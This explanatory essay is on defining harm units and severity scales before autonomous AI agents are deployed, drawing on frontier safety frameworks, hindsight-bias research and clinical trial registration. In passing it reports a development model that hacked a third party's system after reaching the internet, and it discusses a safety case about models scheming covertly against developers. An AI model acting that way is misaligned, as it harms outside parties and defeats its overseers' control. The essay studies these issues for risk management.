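# Defining Units of Harm Before Autonomous AI Systems Are Deployed

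## What it means to fix a unit of harm in advance

A unit of harm is a measure of damage, such as deaths, dollars lost, people affected or injuries per million miles. Fixing the unit in advance means choosing that measure, and deciding how much of it is too much, before a system goes into use and before anyone knows how it will behave. Older industries do this routinely. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both figures as a contrast with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers had begun to name abilities that worried them,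 but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

A rule of this kind is a pre-commitment, which its author publishes before the outcome so that it will bind later decisions. The main reason to decide early is that later judgements are less trustworthy. A company with a finished model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues list protection against this motivated reasoning as one benefit of setting a limit beforehand. People with no money at stake are still prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

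Setting limits early has drawbacks too. A company that can no longer dispute the limit can still skew the risk estimate it compares with the limit, because estimates of AI risk are imprecise enough to allow it. A developer may also know too little to set a limit in advance. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) ask when a developer can be confident that it knows enough about a changing, general-purpose system to set its objectives at all.

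### Where the practice came from

In AI the practice dates from 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections and when it would have to stop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's capabilities outran its safety procedures as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, explained the general idea and predicted that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately.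 OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, followed in December.

Sixteen companies from several countries, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, adopted the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They signed a set of voluntary commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced. The text, archived online as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and to explain how it chose them. Each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. The signatories had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

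Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published what is usually called a frontier safety framework by December 2025. In this document, a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Nine of the twelve defined thresholds by what a model can do, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

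### The terms

"Harm unit" is a convenient name for the quantity in which harm is counted, but it is not an established term, and the nearest established terms each cover something slightly different. A severity metric expresses how bad a harm is. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts, but this doesn't specify which quantity to measure. Impact criteria, which the international standards body ISO calls risk criteria, are the benchmarks an organisation adopts before it assesses a risk. They include the unit, but also the limit of what is acceptable and the rules for choosing between options. The term closest in spirit is the primary outcome of a clinical trial, the one result that researchers name beforehand as the test of a treatment so that they cannot pick a favourable result afterwards.

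A human life is one example of a unit of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins its definition of "severe harm" with death. If a company uses the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollar losses, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, it can hold the two dangers to the same standard. But neither unit captures the harm when a system discriminates against job applicants.

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels, each defined by an amount or kind of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top level of a five-level scale covers more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. It also covers financial losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, so two events whose losses differ a hundredfold can share a rating, which is a reason not to do arithmetic with such ratings. *Measuring AI harms with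 multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 recorded incidents rated from 0 to 5 and cautions that the ratings give an order but don't show that the steps between them are equal, so two incidents at level 2 do not add up to one at level 4.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm that a developer or regulator will accept, such as the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a described ability of a model that, once reached, requires stronger safeguards. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access but no human direction, it can discover previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

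The capability threshold is a proxy for harm, used because an ability is easier to test than a risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well everyone else has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk would be acceptable.

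A baseline is the situation against which a model's added danger is measured. It can be fixed at a date. OpenAI, for example, asks whether a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat more than the tools available in 2021 would have. A baseline can also move, as when a developer compares a new model with its own previous one or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total danger, because each model adds only a little to the last.

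A trigger is the finding that obliges someone to act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September. The wording of a trigger therefore affects when the obligation begins, since a developer may be unable to rule out a capability weeks before it can show that the model has it.

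### From a unit to a revised definition

To see how these parts fit together, suppose a bank lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, make payments for its customers.

1. The bank chooses a unit: dollars that customers lose.
2. It divides the unit into levels: under $1,000, from $1,000 to $100,000, and above $100,000.
3. It ties the levels to a sign it can measure before launch, say the share of test payments that the agent sends to the wrong account.
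4. It attaches a response. If more than one payment in 10,000 goes astray, the agent loses access to accounts until engineers have fixed it.
5. After launch it classifies events. One day the agent sends $40,000 to a stranger, and the bank gets all of it back three days later.
6. It revises the definitions, perhaps because of what it learned from such events, perhaps because the old ones had become inconvenient.

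In step 1, the bank could reasonably have written a rule that counts the customer's loss as $40,000 or one that counts it as nothing. If it wrote neither, it has to decide at step 5, when everyone already knows which answer is cheaper. The event falls in the middle level if the loss counts as $40,000, but if it counts as nothing, the event is a near miss, one that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it may never enter the statistics.

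Step 3 is the most likely to go wrong unnoticed, because after it the bank monitors only the sign, not the harm itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a test for a good sign, which is that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The Seoul text sets a weaker standard, that it should be possible to assess whether someone has breached a threshold. Neither test shows that the sign tracks the harm. For example, evaluators could agree on the agent's error rate on small test payments while its rare errors on large payments caused all the damage.

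As for step 6, the Seoul commitments expressly allow it. A company's approach "may evolve", provided it tells the public what changed and why.

### Why autonomy makes the choice harder

A person who asks a chatbot for advice has a last chance to notice that the advice is dangerous before acting on it. An agent that acts without step-by-step approval removes that chance, so the person's judgement about harm has to be written into the rules beforehand. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI harms are difficult to trace afterwards to particular design choices, that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that agents working under reduced oversight add to the uncertainty. A harm unit therefore needs a rule about causes. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, which counts any harm that would not have happened without the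 model. They find that this test alone includes far too much, and suggest that a threshold might count only direct effects, which would include harm to users or harm by criminals using the model but exclude the lost wages of workers whom AI displaces.

An agent may also act on people who never agreed to use it. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that an outside testing company had misconfigured its setup and the model had got onto the internet. A developer that counted only harm to its users would have recorded no harm, as would one that started counting on the day of release. The second case suggests that settling the definition just before deployment is too late.

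Volume also affects the rating. Suppose the bank's agent makes ten million payments a month and sends one in 10,000 astray, at $50 each, which is within the bank's limit. Rated one at a time, all thousand errors fall in the lowest level. Together they cost $50,000 a month, which is the middle level, and $150,000 a quarter, which is the top one. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, so the bank has to choose whether to rate a payment, a month or a quarter before it sees the totals. The effect can be much larger with widely used models, because one fault can spread to every application built on the same model.

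Some definitions leave out small, frequent harms altogether. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes a passage in which Google DeepMind researchers place at one end of their spectrum the principle that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". That principle may be sensible for a team worried about catastrophe, but it excludes the typical failure of a system that fails often and in small ways.

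### Three commitments that come apart

A company's "safety commitment" consists of at least three commitments, and the company can keep any one of them while dropping another. A commitment to a definition fixes what will count as harm, or as a dangerous ability. A commitment to a measurement fixes who will test for it, how and when. A commitment to a response fixes what the company will do about the result, such as adding safeguards or stopping. METR separated them from the start, listing limits, evaluation and response as distinct components of a good policy, along with protections and accountability.

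DeepMind's case shows how other work can go ahead while a definition stays open. The external review examined a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This one aimed to show that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers. The reviewers found no formal definition of the severe harm in question. They would have expected a medical safety case to specify patient outcomes, or one for cars to use an injury scale. DeepMind's researchers deliberately left the exact threshold unspecified because they thought society should set it. Their position is reasonable, and Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. But deferring to society works only if someone outside the company does set the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for checking,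 before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Anthropic has loosened the response it commits to in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed the policy substantially. A personal commentary published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a move away from "hard commitments" and adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic still has a duty to examine and report, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) devotes long sections to risk reports and their external review.

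OpenAI did something closer to the reverse. Its framework committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August, and the company paused work on Astra when it found that the model might have reached that threshold. When it announced the pause, OpenAI also said that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

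## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of harm

The bank in the earlier example never wrote down whether $40,000 that comes back after three days counts as a loss. Someone has to decide once the money is back, and that person can distort the judgement by mistake or on purpose. Mistakes happen because people who know how an event ended can't easily judge it as they would have beforehand, an effect psychologists have measured for fifty years. Deliberate distortion is possible when an event has several true descriptions and the person has a reason to prefer one of them. Medicine has tried to guard against this by having researchers publicly register what they will measure, with mixed results.

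### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is an error about probability. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group saw only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated, in the light of the account, how probable each ending had been.

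In one run, students who had read that the British won put the probability of a British victory at 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who had seen no ending. Fischhoff repeated the design with four events and several classes, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had been told an ending rated it as more probable than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

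The outcome students believed also changed how relevant they judged the facts in the account to be. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. This should worry anyone who reviews incidents, because much of a review consists of picking out the warnings that somebody should have noticed.

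People should learn from outcomes, so raising an estimate after reading an ending isn't necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff concedes that someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars should raise the estimate after they win a fifth. So in a second experiment he asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. If they had simply learned something, they should have been able to set it aside, but they mostly couldn't. The gap was 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

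Fischhoff also describes a study of predictions about Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. This kind of result is the best argument I know for writing forecasts down.

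 Nobody can correct a false memory of a forecast by trying harder, but anyone can look the forecast up.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found that knowing the outcome had an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Roughly, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than 65% of the people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. The effect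 on judgements about real harm is therefore probably smaller than 0.39.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, gives the effect in that study as 0.60 standard deviations and also lists two failed replications. One of these, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), was a Brazilian study of 431 people that found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all its comparisons combined. The bias looks secure because many other designs have produced it, but its size in any particular setting is much less certain.

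### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is an error in judging decisions. A person who knows the exact probabilities can still think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. In practice, outcome bias mixes with hindsight bias, because a bad result makes the danger look more obvious, and ignoring an obvious danger looks like poor judgement. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the two by telling people the probabilities.

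In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3, incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the gap averaged 0.70. The design probably understated the effect, because the same students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

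In a later experiment, students judged a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and who would learn how the gamble came out even if he declined it. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but at only 9.3 if it would have won. A developer that holds back a model might likewise get less credit for its caution if a competitor then releases a similar one without trouble.

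The heart case result held up well in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), which gave the case to 692 people online and this time showed each person only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Both effects are much larger than the pooled figure for hindsight bias, though they come from a single scenario.

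It is less clear whether all of this should be called bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no but still let it count, which is an error by their own standard. In the replication, only 44 people said the outcome should not count. They also showed the effect, at 0.64 standard deviations, but most of the other participants openly endorsed counting the outcome.

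People who judge a decision by its outcome may even be right to do so outside the laboratory. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can legitimately reveal what a decision maker knew, and that this matters most when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. Their experiments ruled this out by giving participants every relevant fact. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for having no systematic way to treat outcomes as evidence about the quality of a decision. An outsider judging an AI company is in the same position as a court, because the company knows far more about its tests than it publishes. A serious accident is some evidence that the tests were poor, but not proof, just as an uneventful month doesn't prove that they were good.

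### Experts and juries

Knowing the outcome also affects how physicians judge other physicians' work. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which something had gone wrong under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

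The study design can't show whether the physicians thought the worse injury was more foreseeable or simply judged the care more harshly. Either way, the severity of the harm affected their judgement of fault, even though they were specialists working in their own field. If a company asks one panel to rate both how bad an incident was and whether its staff acted reasonably, it should expect the first answer to influence the second.

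The experiment most like a decision about deployment concerns a drawbridge. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording about the city of Duluth, which had to decide whether to pay a bridge operator through the winter. Without one, ice and debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage. American negligence law often uses a rule that a precaution is due when its cost is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Here the rule gives

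$100,000 < P × $1,000,000,

so the city should hire the operator if the yearly probability of a flood, P, is above 10%.

One group heard the evidence in a planning hearing set before any flood, and only 6 of 25 people (24%) would have hired the operator. A second group heard the same evidence in a trial set after a flood had damaged a bakery, and was told to judge the city by what it could have known at the time. Even so, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring the operator, the same choice that about three quarters of the first group would have made.

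This result suggests that fixing a harm unit is not enough to solve the problem. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the unit was dollars, both sides agreed on the size of the loss, and the threshold was 10%. Participants had to estimate only the probability of a flood, but knowing the outcome still influenced their judgement through that estimate. Some may even have chosen their verdict first. The estimates clustered on either side of the threshold, with 14 people answering 5% and 11 answering 15%, and people who reached the same verdict gave similar estimates whether or not they knew of the flood. If a company fixes its risk threshold but estimates the risk only after an incident, knowing the outcome can influence its judgement in the same way.

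The experiment is limited because its participants were students who did not deliberate as a jury would, and because a trial invites blame, unlike a planning meeting. But a review quoted in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that the overwhelming majority of negligence studies have found a hindsight effect.

### Warnings do little

A third group in the drawbridge experiment heard the trial with a warning from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these 25 people, 14 (56.0%) found the city liable, compared with 57.7% without the warning. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 15 or 20 percentage points, so it doesn't show on its own that warnings are useless.

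The wider research gives stronger evidence that hindsight bias is hard to reduce. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which researchers failed to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers or explaining the bias to them. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect" but that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might work.

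Some methods reduce hindsight bias more than others because they change the task. In several of the studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review, participants showed less bias when they had to state reasons why another outcome could have occurred, although no method removed the bias completely. One method tested in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) worked better. With it, judges who knew of a bad outcome rated the auditors about as favourably as judges who knew of no outcome.

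The simplest way to keep the outcome from affecting a judgement is to hide it. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, recommends this for reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes, together with an independent panel that examines the process of care. A court can't easily hide the outcome, because jurors know from the lawsuit itself that something went wrong. An AI developer could do so more easily, by giving reviewers an agent's logs up to the moment before the harm, mixed with logs from days without harm, and asking which ones should have caused alarm. If the reviewers can't pick out the real incident, the company has good reason to doubt that the warning signs were obvious.

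### Choosing the measure on purpose

Deliberate reframing is a different problem, in which an interested party chooses, from several defensible ways to measure an event, the one that makes it look small or large. In the bank example, if the $40,000 payment was the only one of ten million to go astray that month, several different reports might all be true. The bank could report an error rate of one in ten million, or a net loss of zero. A rival could report the largest misdirected payment of the year, and the customer could report three days without the money for a house.

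A fact-checker could in principle catch a hindsight-biased estimate by comparing it with an earlier forecast. That check doesn't work when someone picks a flattering measure of harm after learning the outcome, because the distortion is in the choice of measure, not in the figures. The person who chose it can also easily deny the distortion, since they can usually give a respectable reason for their choice. Motivated reasoning falls somewhere between hindsight bias and deliberate selection, as when a manager sincerely comes to believe that net loss was always the natural measure.

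Hindsight and outcome bias mostly change how much blame people assign, while reframing changes how much harm they record. After a serious accident, the public and the courts will tend to overrate how foreseeable it was, and the company will want to underrate how bad it was. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they come from different people and concern different quantities. Harsh blame also gives the company a stronger motive to understate the severity, so someone can be found culpable for an event that is recorded as minor.

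After a near miss, the two pressures can work in the same direction. Nobody was hurt, so the decision that led to the event looks better than it was, and the company would rather not count the event. The experiments only partly support the claim that a good outcome makes a decision look better than it was. Baron and Hershey's study and the replication compared good outcomes with bad ones but had no group that judged the decision without knowing the outcome, so they can't show how much of the difference in judgements comes from excess praise after a success. Still, an incident log may contain few near misses only because everyone involved was content to leave them out. Other parties, such as a plaintiff, a competitor or a campaigner, may gain from a large number, so both sides in a dispute over the severity of an AI incident can select the numbers that suit them.

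Fixing the unit of harm in advance counters reframing more directly than it counters hindsight bias, because it stops people from choosing a measure after the outcome is known. It doesn't correct their estimate of what others should have foreseen. The remedy for that is a dated forecast or a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome.

### What happened when medicine fixed its measures

Clinical trials are the longest-running test of whether fixing a measure in advance works. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure, hospital visits and many other outcomes. If the drug is useless and the researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who chooses the primary outcome after seeing the data can therefore usually find an apparent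 success to report without fabricating data.

Registration is meant to prevent this. Before the trial begins, the researchers record the primary outcome in a dated entry in a public database. The American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 a group of leading medical journals began requiring registration for publication.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Only the later trials had registered their primary outcomes in advance.

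Registration probably explains some of the fall of 49 percentage points, perhaps much of it, by reducing wishful reporting. But a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't establish how much, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and researchers may already have found the treatments that worked best. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, but the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results.

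The COMPare project examined whether researchers kept to what they had registered. A team led by the physician Ben Goldacre at Oxford spent six weeks in late 2015 checking every trial published in five leading medical journals against its registry entry or an earlier protocol. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, report that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write a letter of correction. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without saying so.

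The 87% figure includes trials whose researchers silently dropped or added outcomes, as well as those that swapped primary outcomes, so it doesn't mean that 58 trials reversed their main finding. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, objected that the team relied on early registry entries and disregarded legitimate later amendments to the protocols. This objection is fair for some trials, but it is weaker as a defence of the papers, because readers who aren't told about an amendment can't judge whether it was legitimate.

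The journals' response may be the more useful finding for anyone designing a similar system. They published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Some journals printed every letter they received and others printed none. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare changes to their outcomes, and the evidence of breaches was public, but in most cases the journals didn't correct the record.

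Registration without auditing therefore made outcome switching detectable, since anyone could compare the registered outcomes with the published ones. It seems to have protected primary outcomes better than secondary ones, which makes sense if reviewers and readers look mainly at the headline result. But it left volunteers to make the comparison trial by trial and then persuade an editor to take any discrepancy seriously.

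### How far the comparison holds for AI

The case for registration applies best to the tests developers run before release. A company can run many evaluations of the same dangerous ability, with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts, and the results will vary partly by chance. If it chooses afterwards which evaluation counts, it has the same freedom as the researcher with 20 outcomes, although it usually wants to find no effect, while the researcher wants to find one. Naming the decisive test and its passing score beforehand removes that freedom in both cases.

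The analogy is weaker for harm after release. A trial has a control group, an end date and a short list of plausible effects. An agent in general use has none of these, and its first serious accident may be a kind that nobody listed. A developer will therefore have honest reasons to revise its definitions more often than a cardiologist does. Medicine's rule allows such changes as long as researchers declare them, and the Seoul commitments contain a similar condition. A stricter version would have the company rate each incident under both the old and new definitions, so that readers could see whether the revision had made the event seem less serious.

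Two further differences make the AI case harder. First, medical journals could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, and researchers need publication, whereas most AI developers can sell to customers without the approval of any comparable gatekeeper. Second, the COMPare team could work from public documents, comparing the promise in the registry with the results in the journal. After an AI incident, the promise may be public, but the logs that would show whether the company kept it are on the company's own servers, so checking would require outside auditors with access to them.

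## How a severity scale is built, and where scales have failed

An auditor with complete access to a company's logs would still need a severity scale, which is a rule for turning the logs' contents into a rating. Building a scale requires choosing units, setting the cut-offs between levels and deciding how far apart the levels should be. It also requires deciding how to combine different kinds of harm, and whether to score single events, total harm or harm per use. Any of these choices can change which of two accidents is rated worse.

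### Deciding what counts as harm

Before people can measure a harm, they have to agree that one occurred. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) recognise an AI harm only if a person, place or thing suffers or nearly suffers harm, an AI system is present, and the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently. They developed these criteria at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, after labelling about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near misses.

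By this test, Hoffmann and Frase count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model had trouble recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. They exclude a 2017 accident in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had left its brakes off after a maintenance check.

Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish actual harm from potential harm. Suppose a self-driving car misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, they call the result a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a "near miss". If the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", a fault that could plausibly hurt someone later. A scale that rates only harm events would count only the first case, even though the fault is the same in all three.

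Annotators reportedly agreed most readily about deaths and argued more about harms that nobody can observe directly. One disputed case was an AI camera at a Scottish football club that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Fans missed the game, which might count as emotional distress or only as disappointment. Easy agreement is probably one reason so many scales start with deaths and money, but it is weak evidence that those harms matter most. The CSET framework does not rate severity, which was left to later work. Its version for the database counts both scraped skin and death as tangible harm.

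### Cut-offs and the distance between levels

Once a unit is chosen, cut-offs turn amounts into levels, which discards information. With a boundary at $10 million, losses of $9.9 million and $10.1 million get different ratings, while losses of $10.1 million and $99 million may get the same one. Anyone rated just above a boundary has a reason to dispute small sums. Legal thresholds have this problem too, including those in DORA, the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance.

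If a five-level scale rises in even steps of $20 million, the top level begins at $80 million, so losses of $100 million and $100 billion get the same rating. Tenfold steps cover a much wider range with the same number of levels, so they suit accidents, whose costs vary enormously. But averaging the levels on a tenfold scale is misleading. Suppose a company has 100 Level 2 incidents one year. The next year it has 86 at Level 2, 13 at Level 1 and one at Level 5. Its average severity has fallen from 2.0 to 1.9, although the damage has risen about elevenfold.

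Levels can also describe kinds of harm instead of amounts. In cancer drug trials, physicians commonly use the US National Cancer Institute's grades for adverse events, which are 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe), 4 (life-threatening) and 5 (death). They judge separately whether the drug caused the event. An AI developer could separate the two judgments in the same way, so that reviewers can settle how bad an outcome was before anyone argues about blame.

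### One accident with three ratings

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records, and over one weekend the agent attaches the wrong allergy and medication lists to 40,000 patients. Four of them die after receiving drugs they should not have been given. The group spends $30 million restoring the records and providing extra care. In the same month, an agent that books freight cancels thousands of valid orders. Nobody is hurt, but 900 customers lose a total of $600 million.

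A regulator has published this scale, with tenfold steps in each column:

| Level | Deaths | Money lost | People affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | under $1 million | under 100 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | $1 million to $10 million | 100 to 999 |
| 3 | 10 to 99 | $10 million to $100 million | 1,000 to 9,999 |
| 4 | 100 to 999 | $100 million to $1 billion | 10,000 to 99,999 |
| 5 | 1,000 or more | over $1 billion | 100,000 or more |
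| **Hospital** | **Level 2** | **Level 3** | **Level 4** |
| **Freight** | **Level 1** | **Level 4** | **Level 2** |

The hospital accident causes more deaths and affects more people, while the freight accident causes a greater financial loss. To get a single rating, the regulator needs a rule for combining the columns.

If the highest level in any column sets the rating, both accidents are at Level 4. The hospital accident reaches that level only because of the number of corrupted records, so its rating would be the same if nobody had died. If the regulator instead values each death at $10 million, the hospital accident costs $70 million and the freight accident costs $600 million, more than eight times as much. The two totals would be equal only if each death were valued at $142.5 million, unless the regulator also put a price on corrupted records. A rule that compares deaths first, and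 uses money only to break ties, ranks the hospital accident as worse however large the freight accident's financial losses become.

All of these rules are defensible, and each contains a moral judgement about how to trade lives against property. The highest-level rule has a practical advantage for triggers, because a company can't offset a terrible result in one column with good results in the others. But it ignores every column except the worst.

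The columns need definitions as well. Suppose that of the 40,000 patients, 2,500 saw a doctor before the hospital corrected the error, and 60 received the wrong treatment. The accident is at Level 4 if "affected" means all 40,000, Level 3 if it means the 2,500, and Level 1 if it means the 60. If insurers repay $25 million of the $30 million, the hospital's own loss drops from Level 3 to Level 2. The bank left the same questions open about its returned $40,000.

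### Events, totals and rates

The bank had to choose between rating single payments and rating totals over a month or a quarter. A third option is to divide the harm by how much people use the system. Suppose the hospital's agent corrupted 2% of the two million records it processed, and human clerks used to corrupt 3%. The hospital could truthfully report that automation had cut the error rate by a third. But the clerks' mistakes were scattered over years, whereas the agent made 40,000 similar mistakes in a weekend, faster than pharmacists could catch them. The error rate is a reasonable guide to who should do the routine work, but a poor guide to whether the hospital could survive the agent's worst weekend.

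Most counts of AI incidents have no denominator. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, including 279 since the start of 2025. These figures are good evidence that people are reporting more incidents, but they can't show whether the average use of AI has become more dangerous, because nobody knows how many uses there were.

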